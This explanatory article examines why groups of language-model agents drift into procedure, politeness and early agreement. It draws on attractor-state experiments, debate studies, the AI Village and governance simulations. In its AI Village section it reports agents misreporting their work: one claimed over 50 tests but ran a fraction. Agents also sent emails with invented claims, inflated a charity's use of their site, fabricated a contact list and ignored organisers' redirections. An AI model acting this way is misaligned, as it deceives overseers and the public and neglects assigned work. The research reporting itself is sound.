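# Why groups of language model agents drift into procedural talk instead of substance

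## What counts as process, politeness and substance in a group discussion

A language model agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with instructions and often tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Developers increasingly connect several agents, so that what one writes becomes input to another, and ask the group to answer a question, write software or act out a committee meeting. With little structure, such groups often drift off their subject. The agents start writing rules and plans, thank each other at length, or agree before any of them has tested an answer.

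The Alignment Forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* gives an example from an experiment on attractor states, the styles or subjects that a model's long conversations keep settling into. Two copies of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, talked to each other for 30 turns after an opening line that let them choose the subject. They ended up drafting a "Growth Contract", a sort of career plan, although there was no person whose career it could plan. One copy praised version 3 because "the gate now covers commitment, priority, and measurability", and asked its partner for a job function, a domain and a constraint. The partner complimented the new ordering, issued version 3.1 and asked for the same three facts. When the first copy answered that it had no job, its partner filled in "engineering" and offered four projects to choose from for the contract.

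Messages in a group discussion can be sorted by what they are about. *Substance*, or object-level content, states, supports, tests or changes a claim about the question the group has to answer. *Process talk* is about how the group should work: its rules, roles, plans, formats, records and next steps. *Politeness* covers greetings, thanks, praise and farewells, which would fit a conversation about anything. *Consensus* means that all members give the same answer, and a consensus message, such as "I agree", accepts an answer without adding a reason. "I agree, because the second figure leaves out tax" is substance because it supports the answer with a reason.

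A practical test of whether a message is substance is to delete it and see whether the case for any answer changes. The result depends on the question. A message about voting thresholds is substance when a group is drafting rules for a housing cooperative, but process talk when the group is estimating the cooperative's heating bill. The contract between the two copies of GPT-5.2 is an unusually pure example of process talk, though it displaced no substance because they had no question to answer.

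### How a conversation between agents is run

A language model keeps no memory of a conversation between messages, so at each agent's turn the program sends the model its instructions (the system prompt) and the transcript so far. The model writes one message, which the program adds to the transcript before calling the next model. The system prompt can be very short. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) put seven different models in a group chat to plan a fictional project, such as a food delivery app. The system prompt gave each agent its own nickname and the others' nicknames, but no roles or rules.

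Chat models use a format with two roles, a user who asks and an assistant who answers. A conversation between agents has no user, so the program usually puts the other agent's messages in the user role. Each model is then the assistant from its own side and receives its partner's words as if a person had typed them. A reader commenting on *models have some pretty funny attractor states* noticed a trace of this format in one transcript, where a copy of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, began a message with what the reader understood to be the tag for the human's turn.

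Someone also has to decide who speaks next, who sees what, and when to stop. Becker (2024), in *Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving*, reviewed 20 earlier studies and found that agents may speak in a fixed order, or a moderator, often another agent, may choose the next speaker. An agent may see the whole transcript or only part of it. The discussion may end when the agents agree, or when a classifier judges that they probably never will. Some systems have no turns. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026), five agents worked at their own pace, and each could read or ignore a shared message board.

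Many experiments fix the number of turns, so the program keeps requesting messages after the agents have nothing left to add. In the Alignment Forum experiment, copies of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, sometimes used these turns to exchange farewells about harbors, tides and guiding stars, with each goodbye prompting another.

The best-known way to make agents discuss a question is multi-agent debate, which goes back to *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Each agent first answers alone. The program then sends every agent the others' answers as a user message and asks for an updated response, and it may repeat this for several rounds. At the end it takes the answer the agents have settled on or, in many later versions, the most common one. Du and colleagues mostly used three copies of a ChatGPT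 model and two rounds. On arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 67% for a single agent to 82% after debate.

An example from Du and colleagues shows that substance can be hard to tell from mere agreement. Two agents were asked how many gems are in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent guessed 225, while the other calculated 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. After reading its partner's solution, the first agent corrected the number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and arrived at 560. That message is substance despite the mistake, because it changes a claim and gives a reason. On its next turn the agent wrote that it agreed with its partner and gave 595, with no calculation. The answer is right, but we can't tell from the transcript whether the agent had found its error or had just given way. Giving way because others hold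 a different answer, regardless of their reasons, is conformity. Du and colleagues described their agents as "agreeable" in general, and got longer debates and better answers from prompts that made the agents more stubborn.

### Coding a discussion message by message

Social scientists faced the same sorting problem with human groups. *A Set of Categories for the Analysis of Small Group Interaction* (Bales, 1950) describes interaction process analysis, a method in which a trained observer watches a meeting and assigns each remark, nod or laugh to one of twelve categories. Six categories concern the task: giving or asking for information, opinions and suggestions. The other six concern relations between members, with three positive (solidarity, release of tension such as joking, and agreement) and three negative (disagreement, tension and antagonism).

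Bales had scored about 23,000 acts by then, in groups that ranged from nursery school children to college faculty. Roughly two thirds of the acts were about the task, and the rest were social. Opinions made up 30% of all acts and information 21%, and agreement (12%) was nearly twice as common as disagreement (7%). He did not know how biased this collection was, so the figures are only a rough guide to what people do in groups. Still, they suggest that a third of a group's talk can be social without the meeting being a failure.

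The method carries over to agents easily enough. Suppose three agents have to decide whether a town library should open on Sundays instead of Mondays, and write these six (invented) messages:

| | Message | Bales's category | Kind of message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Last year's Sunday trial drew 140 visitors a day. Mondays draw 90. | Gives information (task) | Substance |
| 2 | Let's each score both options from 1 to 5 and keep the scores in a table. | Gives suggestion (task) | Process talk |
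| 3 | Thank you both, what a wonderful way to frame this. | Shows solidarity (social) | Politeness |
| 4 | I doubt the 140. The trial ran during exams, when students fill the library. | Disagrees (social), then gives opinion (task) | Substance |
| 5 | I agree with everyone. Sundays it is. | Agrees (social) | Consensus |
| 6 | Version 3 of the scoring table now includes a tie-break rule. | Gives information (task) | Process talk |

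Messages 1 and 6 fall in the same category, though only message 1 has anything to do with the library. Bales's scheme groups them by design, because it records what an act does for the group's problem-solving. In his own sample meeting, the chairman's remark that half the time has gone and his answer about the expenditure report both count as information. Message 4 is the most useful message in the discussion, but its opening counts as a negative social reaction. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), which applies the twelve categories to the written reasoning of language models, also puts disagreement on the negative emotional side.

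In *Evaluating Context Sensitivity of Collaboration Behavior in Multi Party Simulation Frameworks*, Vijjini, Mysore and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of three to nine agents with GPT-4.1 and had a second model sort the messages by Bales's categories. In a manual check of 50 messages, 84% of the labels were right. Most messages were suggestions, information, opinions or agreement, and disagreement was rare even when the task was a negotiation. The shortage of disagreement is more informative than the abundance of task talk, because Bales's categories count a suggestion about the library the same as a suggestion about the scoring table.

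Coders can fix this by splitting the task side. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), a study of group discussions that include an AI agent, separates comments on strategy, procedure and how the work has gone from other comments on the task. El Kandoussi's codebook, written for agents, has separate flags for empty courtesies, comments on the process, and agreement. Two language models applied it to 13,786 messages. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would produce, their labels scored 0.94 for courtesies, 0.77 for comments on the process and 0.70 for agreement. So politeness is easy to recognize, but counts of the other two deserve more caution. All three flags fell to zero when El Kandoussi ran each agent alone. A lone agent almost by definition has no one to agree with, but it could have commented on its own process.

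### When process talk helps

Groups need some process talk. In the experiment by Eichhorn and colleagues, five copies of a model had to predict the same eight hidden mathematical functions, and each copy could test only eight inputs per function. Access to a shared message board helped Google's Argon 4 most, raising its average score from 0.63 to 0.94 out of 1. Argon's agents issued more directives than the two other models that clearly gained (18% of message units, against 8 or 9%). In one run that the researchers describe closely, they organized the testing before using up their inputs, and one agent asked the others to hold off on testing until the first results were in. Copies of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 wrote almost nothing but assertions. Most of them solved the problem alone and then posted a summary, which other agents rarely read, and the board hardly changed their scores. Messages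 can therefore be mostly substance and still not help the group. The link between Argon's planning and its gains rests on only a handful of transcripts.

Evidence from human groups also supports this, though less strongly than it first appears. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 138 groups of three people choosing a job candidate when each member held facts that the others lacked. With a language model facilitating in the group chat, messages that coordinated the decision rose by 54%, and the share of groups that unanimously chose the right candidate rose from 33% to 57%. But groups whose members got the same help privately did just as well without a clear rise in coordination, so coordination cannot be the whole explanation. Messages of agreement rose by nearly 60% with either kind of help, and agreeing is part of deciding well if the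 group has shared the facts first.

Process becomes a problem when it displaces the question or never ends. In the library example, voting with scores from 1 to 5 is reasonable, but the process has failed if the group is on its third version of the scoring table and nobody has gone back to discussing the exam season.

### Three separate failures

Drift into procedure, drift into politeness and premature consensus can occur together, as they do in the six library messages, but they don't have to. Agents can argue bitterly over rules, and they can agree too early without thanking each other. Becker found that most agents reached consensus within the first two turns, which leaves little room for drawing up rules or exchanging long farewells.

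Different models also tend to have different habits. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, staged 20-turn debates on controversial topics and had a judge model score each message from 0 to 1 on several traits. In debates between copies of the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.33 for meta-commentary, meaning remarks about the conversation itself, while the next highest model averaged 0.12. Nemotron, a small Nvidia model, scored 0.84 for agreement and 0.03 for rebuttal. Flattery spread most from Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 to their opponents. Most of these models are small or older, and meta-commentary is not quite the same as procedure. Still, a single tendency behind all three failures would not explain why different models lead on different traits, and a remedy for one failure may not help with the others.

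Some researchers hope to oversee AI by having agents discuss work that is too difficult to check directly, while a person or a weaker model judges their arguments. A transcript is little help to the judge if the agents refined their procedure, exchanged compliments or agreed before anyone raised an objection.

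## Where conversations between two models end up

The Growth Contract came out of a February 2026 experiment on self-play (conversations between two or more copies of the same model). The experimenter gave each copy the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and opened each 30-turn conversation with one of five invitations, such as "Feel free to pursue whatever you want". Most models' conversations ended up somewhere odd, in a way that was characteristic of the model and roughly the same for all five invitations.

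Two copies of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast escalated to strings of capital letters about gods and big bangs. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 got stuck less. They criticized each other's claims to honesty, agreed that they had reached a natural end and sent several empty messages, until one remarked that exchanging silence was also a loop. Copies of GPT-5.2 built things, including the contract and a notebook that had reached version 11 and came with a list of changes.

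In the clearest shift from substance to procedure, the models turned a big question into a governance framework and then refined the framework for the rest of the conversation. In one message, a model declared it ready for use, with 15 articles and an annex that would fit on about one printed page. In another, a model complained that several values in a table were off by orders of magnitude, and by then the models were no longer discussing philosophy. The conversation was probably between two different models rather than two copies of GPT-5.2, though the result looks a lot like GPT-5.2's own contracts and notebooks.

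The experimenter also asked one copy to play a human user, hoping to restore a normal conversation. The Grok copy playing the user began as a bored office worker who needed help with a spreadsheet, but several turns later both copies were writing in capitals about fantasy football, beer and the final boss of a video game. The Claude copy playing the user said goodbye more than once and eventually narrated closing a laptop.

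### Two copies of GPT-5.2 talk about climbing

One reader of these results suspected that the opening invitations had influenced them, since a line like "Go wherever feels right" may itself prompt something dreamy. GPT-5.2's conversation about climbing is a useful check because its opening named an ordinary subject.

The first copy praised climbing, asked which kind its partner preferred, and requested a style, level and goal so that it could tailor its advice. The partner said it didn't climb but offered to help anyway and asked for a style and a goal in return, so each copy was waiting for the other to act as the user.

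They then discussed why grades differ between climbing gyms, a question that didn't require a customer. In bouldering, a number such as V5 gives the difficulty of a climb, and climbers like to argue that V5 in one gym is V7 in another. One copy explained that a gym may grade generously, or that its climbs may suit a particular person's strengths. This was a substantive answer, and it led to the sensible advice that grades are best for tracking progress within one gym.

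One copy of the model split the argument over climbing grades into three smaller ones, about calibration, style and rules. It also wrote a sentence to calm someone having that argument, and offered to optimize this "translator" for defusing a quarrel, explaining grades to a non-climber, or adjusting quickly to a new gym. From then on, the two copies worked on shortening the sentence. Eventually one wrote that gym grades are "super local" and that "numbers don't travel", and the other repeated the line word for word. They then cut it to "Grades are local" and "Different gym, different scale", and sent those phrases back and forth.

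The copies started with a claim about grades, moved on to a script for talking about grades, then to editing, and ended up repeating each other. They stayed on the subject of climbing throughout, so a program that checked only whether each message mentioned climbing would have passed the whole conversation.

The experimenter next tried to forbid the habit with a new system prompt. It listed nine things the copies must not do, including designing frameworks or protocols, numbering versions, writing code, and creating decision trees, and ended by asking them to "talk like a person would". With one of the open invitations, the conversation started on a human subject, the feeling of being busy without being satisfied. The copies no longer numbered versions, but by turn 22 the conversation had become a branching decision scheme. One copy told the other to choose two words on behalf of a "hypothetical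 person", one for what was bothering this person and one for the type of work, and promised a single ten-minute task in return. The last message was a set of rules for writing a paragraph, which fixed the opening phrase, required a concrete noun in the second sentence, and banned words such as "maybe".

Combining the bans with climbing worked better. In three runs, GPT-5.2 kept discussing climbing to the end and never reached the slogans. It discussed how a climber's body swings away from the wall like a barn door, and whether to fix a bad position or move through it. The late messages still traced chains of causes, like an engineer looking for a fault. A climber who saw the climbing conversations thought they sounded like people who had read a lot about the sport but never tried it.

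| Opening | No bans | Frameworks and versions banned |
|---|---|---|
| Open invitation | Contracts and notebooks in numbered versions | Branching decision scheme by turn 22 |
| "Talk about climbing" | Slogans about gym grades, repeated | Stayed on climbing in three runs |

Neither the open invitation nor the bans were enough alone. The pattern is suggestive but rests on very few conversations: about five with the open invitation only, three with both, and apparently one in each of the other two conditions. GPT-5.2 also wasn't asked to settle any question in these conversations, such as which gym grades more fairly, so the experiment can't show whether the bans would have led to a better answer or only to a more pleasant conversation.

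### Spiritual bliss and its successors

Anthropic described the best-known attractor state in 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the report on tests that accompanied the model. Researchers connected two copies of the model with openings such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or empty space in place of sentences. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and wrote that it had not intentionally trained for it.

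Ko and Geiping cite the card as evidence that more than 90% of conversations progressed all the way from philosophy to symbols, but the card gives that figure only for the talk of consciousness and uses "most" for what came later. Counts from 200 conversations still show how strong the tendency was. The word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per transcript, and "eternal" 54 times. Emoji use varied more. The spiral emoji appeared in only a sixth of the transcripts, but one transcript contained 2,725 of them.

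The card also reports that when the copies could end the conversation at any time, they usually did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but typically stopped before the spirals and the silence. The most extreme behavior therefore depended on a program that kept prompting them for more messages.

Anthropic also ran automated tests in which Claude had a specific job or role, sometimes a harmful one. In about 13% of these, Claude reached the bliss state within 50 turns. In one example, an auditor was trying to draw out dangerous behavior. Claude began by planning a covert network with cryptocurrency laundering and dead drops, and finished with lines about a gateless gate. So an attractor can pull a model away from its assignment. The 13% figure may not apply to ordinary work, because the tests were designed to provoke misbehavior.

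Anthropic returned to these conversations in its 2026 system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of that part of the card, researchers ran 200 conversations of 30 turns for each of seven Claude models. 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations ended blissfully, but such endings disappeared from the 4.5 generation onward. Instead, between 57% and 66% of conversations between copies of Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 or Haiku 4.5 dwindled to single emoji.

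Mythos Preview stayed coherent for longer. Its copies typically began by asking each other for an unrehearsed account of their uncertainty, and often wrote something together in the middle, such as a sonnet about recursion. They then thanked each other and tried to finish, but the experiment had a fixed number of turns. In 55% of conversations they ended up discussing in circles why they could not stop, which is also process talk because the only subject left is the conversation.

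The subjects also changed between generations. Consciousness was the most common one for Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and Opus 4 (35%), while for Opus 4.6 it was whether the copies were merely performing (46%). The 35% for Opus 4 is much lower than the earlier 90 to 100%, probably because the later test assigned each conversation one main topic, whereas the earlier figure covers every conversation in which consciousness came up. The opening instructions also differed. Attractors are specific to a version of a model, so what one version does, such as writing contracts or talking of eternity, is a poor guide to what the next will do.

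### Repetition without an assistant

All these models had been trained to act as helpful assistants. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) instead connected two base models, Mistral Nemo Base and Llama 2 13B, which have only learned to continue text. The conversations had no system prompt and no user or assistant roles. Each started from one sentence, either taken from a novel, news article, encyclopedia entry or scientific paper, or written by GPT-4o. The models then took turns for 25 rounds of two messages each.

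In 35 of the 50 conversations, the models fell into repetition before the end. One conversation began with a remark about train stations at night, and the first continuations were rather good, describing stations as places for lovers and farewells. A few turns later, the text had moved to coffee shops in three American cities. It ended as a list of places the writer likes to go: the local grocery store, the local pharmacy, the local post office, the local library and so on. Once such a phrase appeared, both models tended to copy it, and neither introduced anything new.

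Some of the remaining 15 conversations drifted far from the opening sentence, occasionally with an abrupt jump to computer code or lists of numbers. The climbing conversation had become repetitive without changing subject, so drift and repetition are separate behaviors.

Maiti and colleagues found the loops by reading the transcripts and labeling them, then looked for an automatic test that would match their labels. They measured how much each message differed from the previous one, both in meaning and in the words used, and flagged a conversation when the difference stayed below a cutoff for three steps in a row. Difference in meaning gave the clearest signal. Because they chose the cutoffs to match their own labels, the test's agreement with those labels isn't independent evidence of the loops.

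The setup made repetition especially likely because each message was limited to 50 tokens (roughly 40 words) and each model saw only the other's latest message. A model that receives only a list of local shops has little else to continue, and it can't tell that the list has been going on for ten turns. An agent that can read the whole transcript has that information. The study does show that two models can get stuck without any training in politeness or helpfulness. Such training can still affect what they get stuck on, as a later section discusses.

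### Measuring an attractor

Reading transcripts helps people discover strange endings, but it is a poor way to compare them because readers remember the conversations that spiral. In work from June 2026, Ko and Geiping tried to measure where conversations go. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 topics, including school uniforms, the death penalty and tuition-free college. They told each agent to write as if in an online forum and gave it a view that it "intrinsically" held, with one agent for the proposal and the other against. Each debate opened with a neutral message.

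The measurement uses a model that turns each text into a list of 384 numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar wording and meaning get similar embeddings, so messages about school uniforms lie close together when the embeddings are treated as positions in space. To remove this effect of topic, Ko and Geiping subtracted the average embedding of all messages on the same topic from each message's embedding. The result reflects how a message differs from others on its topic.

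They then compared endpoints, the final messages of debates between copies of one model. Let *W*(A) be the average squared distance of model A's endpoints from their own center, which is small if A's debates all end alike. Let *D*(A, B) be the average squared distance between an endpoint of A and an endpoint of B. The basin separation score divides the distance to the nearest other model by A's own spread:

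*S*(A) = *D*(A, B) / *W*(A), where B is the model with the smallest *D*(A, B).

The score was above 1 for all eight models, ranging from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping take this as evidence that each model has its own "basin", a region where its debates settle.

A score above 1 is a much weaker result than it sounds. The average squared distance between two clouds of points always equals the spread of one cloud, plus the spread of the other, plus the squared distance between their centers. If *G* stands for that last quantity, the gap, the score becomes:

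*S*(A) = 1 + *W*(B)/*W*(A) + *G*/*W*(A).

No model can score below 1, and two models with exactly the same endpoints would both score 2. Only the last term shows whether models end up in different places on average. It can be worked out from the spreads that Ko and Geiping report:

| Model | Score | Own spread | Nearest model's spread | Gap between centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 1 | 1.99 | 1.09 |
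| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.31 | 1 | 0.24 | 1.07 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

Gemini Flash and Claude Haiku have very different scores, but relative to their own spread, they are about equally distinct from their nearest neighbors. Nemotron is far less distinct by this measure.

A test that shuffles the labels gives better evidence. A silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie closer to their own group than to the next one. With endpoints grouped by model and the 384 dimensions reduced to two, the score was 0.066, which random relabeling almost never reached in 1,000 attempts. So the model does affect where a debate ends, but the regions for different models overlap heavily. Grouping by topic gave a slightly negative score, which is unsurprising because the procedure subtracts each topic's average.

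For three of the eight models, conversations on different topics grew more alike as they went on, as the term "attractor" suggests they would. The spread between topics fell by 40% for Gemini Flash, 37% for GPT-4o mini and 13% for Qwen 3.5. It grew for the other five models, by about half for Claude Haiku. These debates separated by model but stayed quite different from one topic to the next.

Ko and Geiping also checked whether the opposing roles caused this pattern. When both copies were neutral "discussants", the conversations still started close together, and those from different models still moved apart. When they repeated some of the debates three times, the conversations reached similar regions each time, and a second embedding model showed broadly the same pattern. The effect is small but seems fairly stable.

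Embeddings capture a mixture of style and subject, so their similarity can't show whether a discussion is good. Two arguments about school uniforms in the same tone and vocabulary will have similar embeddings even if one rests on a blunder or they reach opposite conclusions. Copies of Grok on opposite sides of a debate came to write similar messages while their stated positions stayed apart, and nobody judged which of the debaters had the better case.

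A judge model's labels for each message bear more directly on substance. Between the first three turns and the last three, the average agreement score rose from 0.28 to 0.69, on a scale from −1 (outright rejection) to 1 (full endorsement). Rebuttals fell from 16% to 6% of argumentative moves, though most of the agents had instructions to defend opposite sides.

Given the same instructions and topics, the two models drifted in different ways. Social remarks with no argument in them grew from 2% to 51% of GPT-4o mini's moves, while comments on the conversation itself grew from 7% to 48% of Claude Haiku's. A single small model labeled the moves, so a change of a few percentage points would mean little, but these changes are large. The Haiku result also fits Anthropic's own tests, in which conversation itself was the most common topic between copies of Haiku 4.5.

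### When two different models meet

If each model has its own habits, a conversation between two different models might end anywhere between those habits. Ko and Geiping ran 17 pairings of different models and compared each debate with the debates each model had with a copy of itself. On average, the two partners' final messages were 24% closer together than the endpoints of their debates with copies. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano came 68% closer, while Grok and Gemini Flash came no closer.

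A model's pull measures how far it shifts toward its partner during a conversation. It is the model's final position on a line from where it ends up when talking with a copy of itself (0) to where its partner ends up when talking with a copy of itself (1). Claude Haiku had the lowest average pull, at 0.27. It shifted less than its partner in all five of its pairings, though the difference was too small to be sure of in the one with Qwen 3.5. When Haiku was paired with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o mini's pull was 0.5 higher than Haiku's.

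GPT-4.1 nano had the highest pull, 0.67, and Ko and Geiping describe it as especially malleable. But it appears in only one of the 17 pairings, with GPT-4o mini, so the high figure may be specific to that pair. Some pull would also appear even if the models didn't influence each other. If a model's debate with its own copy happens to end in an unusual place, its next debate will probably end somewhere more typical, and part of that return counts as movement toward the partner. The figures are therefore probably somewhat too high. Models also moved sideways by about 80% of the line's length, but most of that was the usual variation between topics.

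A group's process talk can come largely from one member. When models debated Claude Haiku, the share of their argumentative moves labeled as comments on the conversation was about 15 percentage points higher than when they debated their own copies. For Nemotron, the next most influential model, the increase was under 4 points.

A debate about banning cell phones in schools shows how procedural talk spreads. Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash Lite began with distraction, emergency calls and how pupils learn to use technology responsibly. Once they agreed, Gemini asked how to put their ideas into practice. Haiku responded with a good question about the discussion itself, asking whether they had "actually stress-tested this consensus" or were only reinforcing it. Gemini praised this "critical metacognitive insight" and agreed that they might be reinforcing a consensus. Later Haiku described the pattern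 in more detail, saying that Gemini would state a position, Haiku would complicate it, Gemini would absorb the complication, and the conversation would become more abstract. Gemini agreed with this too. An objection about emergency calls would have tested their consensus, but they discussed the lack of a test instead and agreed about that as well.

The same thing happened in the February experiment when Claude Sonnet 4.5 talked to Grok. The two invented a color called "synchroil", wrote a five-clause covenant to honor it, and performed a rite. Sonnet then said that they were repeating their own outputs and that it might be better to stop. Grok agreed, citing its "covenant-compass", and they then sent each other a wave emoji between two black squares.

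## How agent teams with a goal come to spend their effort on procedure

The copies of GPT-5.2 that wrote a Growth Contract had nothing else to do, but teams with a job to finish can also spend much of their time on plans, records and rules. Many of the examples come from the AI Village, a public project of AI Digest, which tracks what AI systems can do. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a memory file, and all share a group chat. They work on a new goal every few weeks. The project began in April 2025 with four agents and has grown to 27.

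According to AI Digest's *How the AI Village works*, the organizers put a reminder of the current goal in every agent's system prompt, so forgetting the goal is not an obvious explanation for why the agents spend effort on procedure. The organizers send perhaps one to four steering messages a week, so the agents mostly have to notice for themselves when a plan has gone wrong.

### The Global Data Mosaic

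In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich follows one Village project from its first idea. The agents had a tool for asking people to do things in the physical world and were invited to brainstorm uses for it. Claude Opus 4 proposed a work of art visible from a satellite. Gemini 2.5 scaled this down to a more feasible scavenger hunt.

From then on, every suggestion made the hunt bigger. The agents designed the project, which became known as the Global Data Mosaic, in five minutes. They added time capsules for people to bury around the world, a story that would pass between continents, environmental sensor readings, surveys of civic infrastructure, a QR code at each site, and a launch that would follow the sun across 24 time zones. They called each other's ideas "brilliant" and "exceptionally well-conceived". Meanwhile o3, an OpenAI model, started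 on a flowchart for the data, with a dashboard, automatic location codes and a fallback by email.

Kozobarich points out that each step made sense given the one before. A scavenger hunt needs locations, locations may need metadata, and metadata is easier to read on a dashboard. An agent that looks for something missing in the latest version of a plan will nearly always find it. Proposing an addition takes one sentence, while burying the capsules or maintaining the dashboard comes later and may fall to someone else. Gemini's scavenger hunt is the only proposal in Kozobarich's account that made the plan smaller, and nobody seems to have been responsible for cutting it further. The plan also lacked a specific first goal, such as a hunt with ten players in one town, that would have given the agents a reason to stop designing and start.

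The example has a weakness, because a brainstorm is supposed to produce additions. AI Digest's log also places the Mosaic in a three-day holiday in August 2025, when the organizers had told the agents to do as they pleased, so it didn't displace an assigned goal. It did get in the way of its own purpose, though. According to the log, the agents lost two full days because only o3 could open the Google Form they wanted to share. A human eventually found the right address, and some of the agents then discovered that their browser wouldn't let them type in the form. A form that worked was about the only thing the simplest version of the project needed. (Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the log's summaries, and AI Digest warns that they may contain mistakes.)

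Kozobarich's explanation is that agents have no stable signal that a job is done, so they make up their own. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the Village's agents, wrote that "the path of least resistance is to keep posting". A model's description of itself is poor evidence of what drives its behavior, but agents also stop too soon, which supports the explanation. After a run of short sessions with technical faults, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly promised to make progress and then quit 80 minutes early. When one agent announced that it was wrapping up for the day, others did the same. A missing signal could explain both the continued posting and the early exits, whereas a simple tendency to keep going would not explain the exits.

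### When the organizers set the goal

In July 2025 the organizers asked the agents to design a benchmark for open-ended goals and test themselves on it. According to the log, the agents wrote elaborate documentation for two weeks until someone told them to run the tests, and Claude Opus 4 then ran more than 50 of them. But Tekofsky writes in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, the organizers' review of the year, that Opus 4 claimed more than 50 but had done only a fraction.

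In September the goal was a debate tournament. The agents abandoned it to document supposed software bugs, although one of the organizers repeatedly told them to get back to debating. Of those bugs, 48% could not be reproduced. The agents then had two weeks to run an experiment on human subjects, and chose to study how far people trust recommendations from AI. AI Village's *Research Robots* reports that they recruited 39 participants but forgot to include the experimental condition. Because of this omission, the study they had spent 30 hours on could not answer the question they had chosen.

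The agents put effort into procedure even when fundraising, a goal that should be harder to lose sight of because money raised is easy to count. In their first campaign, in spring 2025, they raised $1,984 for two health charities, though the log records a "tendency to write coordination documents instead of actually fundraising". In a later campaign, for Doctors Without Borders, they reasonably worried that people would not trust an AI that asked for donations. They sensibly chose to rely on official donation links and public receipts rather than on their own good character, under the motto "Verify the rails, not the custodians". But by Kozobarich's account, they then put more effort into building and promoting these checks than into reaching potential donors.

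The agents had fewer ways to reach donors than a human fundraiser would. They were hesitant about creating social media accounts, and rules barred them from contacting strangers. The organizers had introduced this ban after agents sent unwanted messages. During two projects in late 2025, for example, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained invented claims about partnerships with charities or the success of a game. The charity Heifer International had sent a polite and probably automated rejection of a website the agents had built to check who qualifies for benefits, but by the end of the campaign, agents were telling people that Heifer's teams used it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

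Donors therefore had good reason to want proof, and the agents did some of the verification work simply because it was still allowed. Even allowing for the restrictions, Kozobarich concludes that the agents treated verification as the bottleneck when they could have done more outreach. That conclusion is based on observing one campaign. A second campaign with the same restrictions but only one page of receipts would have shown whether the extra checks reduced donations.

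It's also unclear how much of this behavior comes from working in a group. Tekofsky describes o3 and GPT-5 as notorious for neglecting assigned goals to work on spreadsheets for weeks, which an agent can also do alone. When the organizers gave a Village goal to a single agent, it was typically about as effective as the whole Village. So the other agents added little, but they were not clearly the cause of the drift. A group can, however, spread one member's error. When o3 invented a contact list of 93 people for an event, every other agent came to believe it existed, and they wasted more than eight hours.

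Newer models did better. By the end of 2025, GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's habit of abandoning the goal to work on a spreadsheet, although its copies had drifted into paperwork when they had no task. An assigned goal may be enough to suppress the habit, at least for a while. Tekofsky adds that the later agents often become less effective once they have done the most obvious tasks. The problem appeared again in the Doctors Without Borders campaign, which came later still, so better models have not removed it.

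### The constitution that grew to 10,000 words

Andy Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, gave agents a goal that made some procedure unavoidable. He describes the experiment briefly in Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us*. In each session, agents running on Claude, with different goals and personalities, had to divide a fixed pool of tokens. Together they demanded more than the pool held, so they had to compromise. They could propose, debate, amend and vote on policies, and Hall encouraged them to design a constitution as they went.

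The constitution grew from under 200 words to almost 10,000 over twelve sessions. The agents were spending nearly all their joint debating time on procedural amendments and passing little policy. Their legislative jargon was so dense that they worried about loopholes they could no longer track. Kozobarich quotes the agents warning against "becoming bogged down in process at the expense of action", but they kept elaborating their rules afterwards.

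Some of this debate may have been about substance. When tokens are scarce, a change to the voting rules can decide who gets them, and an agent that keeps losing votes on policy has good reason to try to change the rules. Human legislatures fight over procedure for the same reason. Hall doesn't separate amendments that would have shifted tokens from those that only tidied the text. He also doesn't report the number of agents or repeated runs, or a comparison with a group he had not encouraged to write a constitution. The growth may mostly show agents following an open-ended instruction.

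Hall's class later ran a second simulation that left less room for procedure. Thirty students each had an agent with 100 tokens in a virtual chamber, where the agents voted on three shareholder proposals that Hall's team had chosen in advance. The agents could make statements and buy or sell votes, and the software enforced the deals. Hall mentions no power to rewrite the rules, and the agents did not develop much procedure. Instead, they wasted effort on bribery, often paying for votes that other agents already intended to cast. Perhaps agents elaborate whatever the setup lets them change, though the two simulations differed in too many ways to be sure. Hall does not settle on a cause for the odd bribes, but suggests, among other possibilities, that the agents reasoned poorly about strategy or misunderstood majority voting. He also remarks that the agents did not really care about their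 tokens, which were connected to nothing real. If that was also true in the first experiment, the tokens may not have given agents much incentive to make policy there either.

A controlled study suggests that rules written by agents can be a problem even when writing them takes almost no time. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents played three kinds of simulated game. In one condition, each agent could propose up to two amendments to the group's constitution every ten turns, and the group voted at once, without debate. In another, an automated optimizer outside the group had evolved the constitution. Across 180 runs, the evolved rules did significantly better than the agents' own in games that depended on collective action. The study found no benefit from either method in a trading game between pairs.

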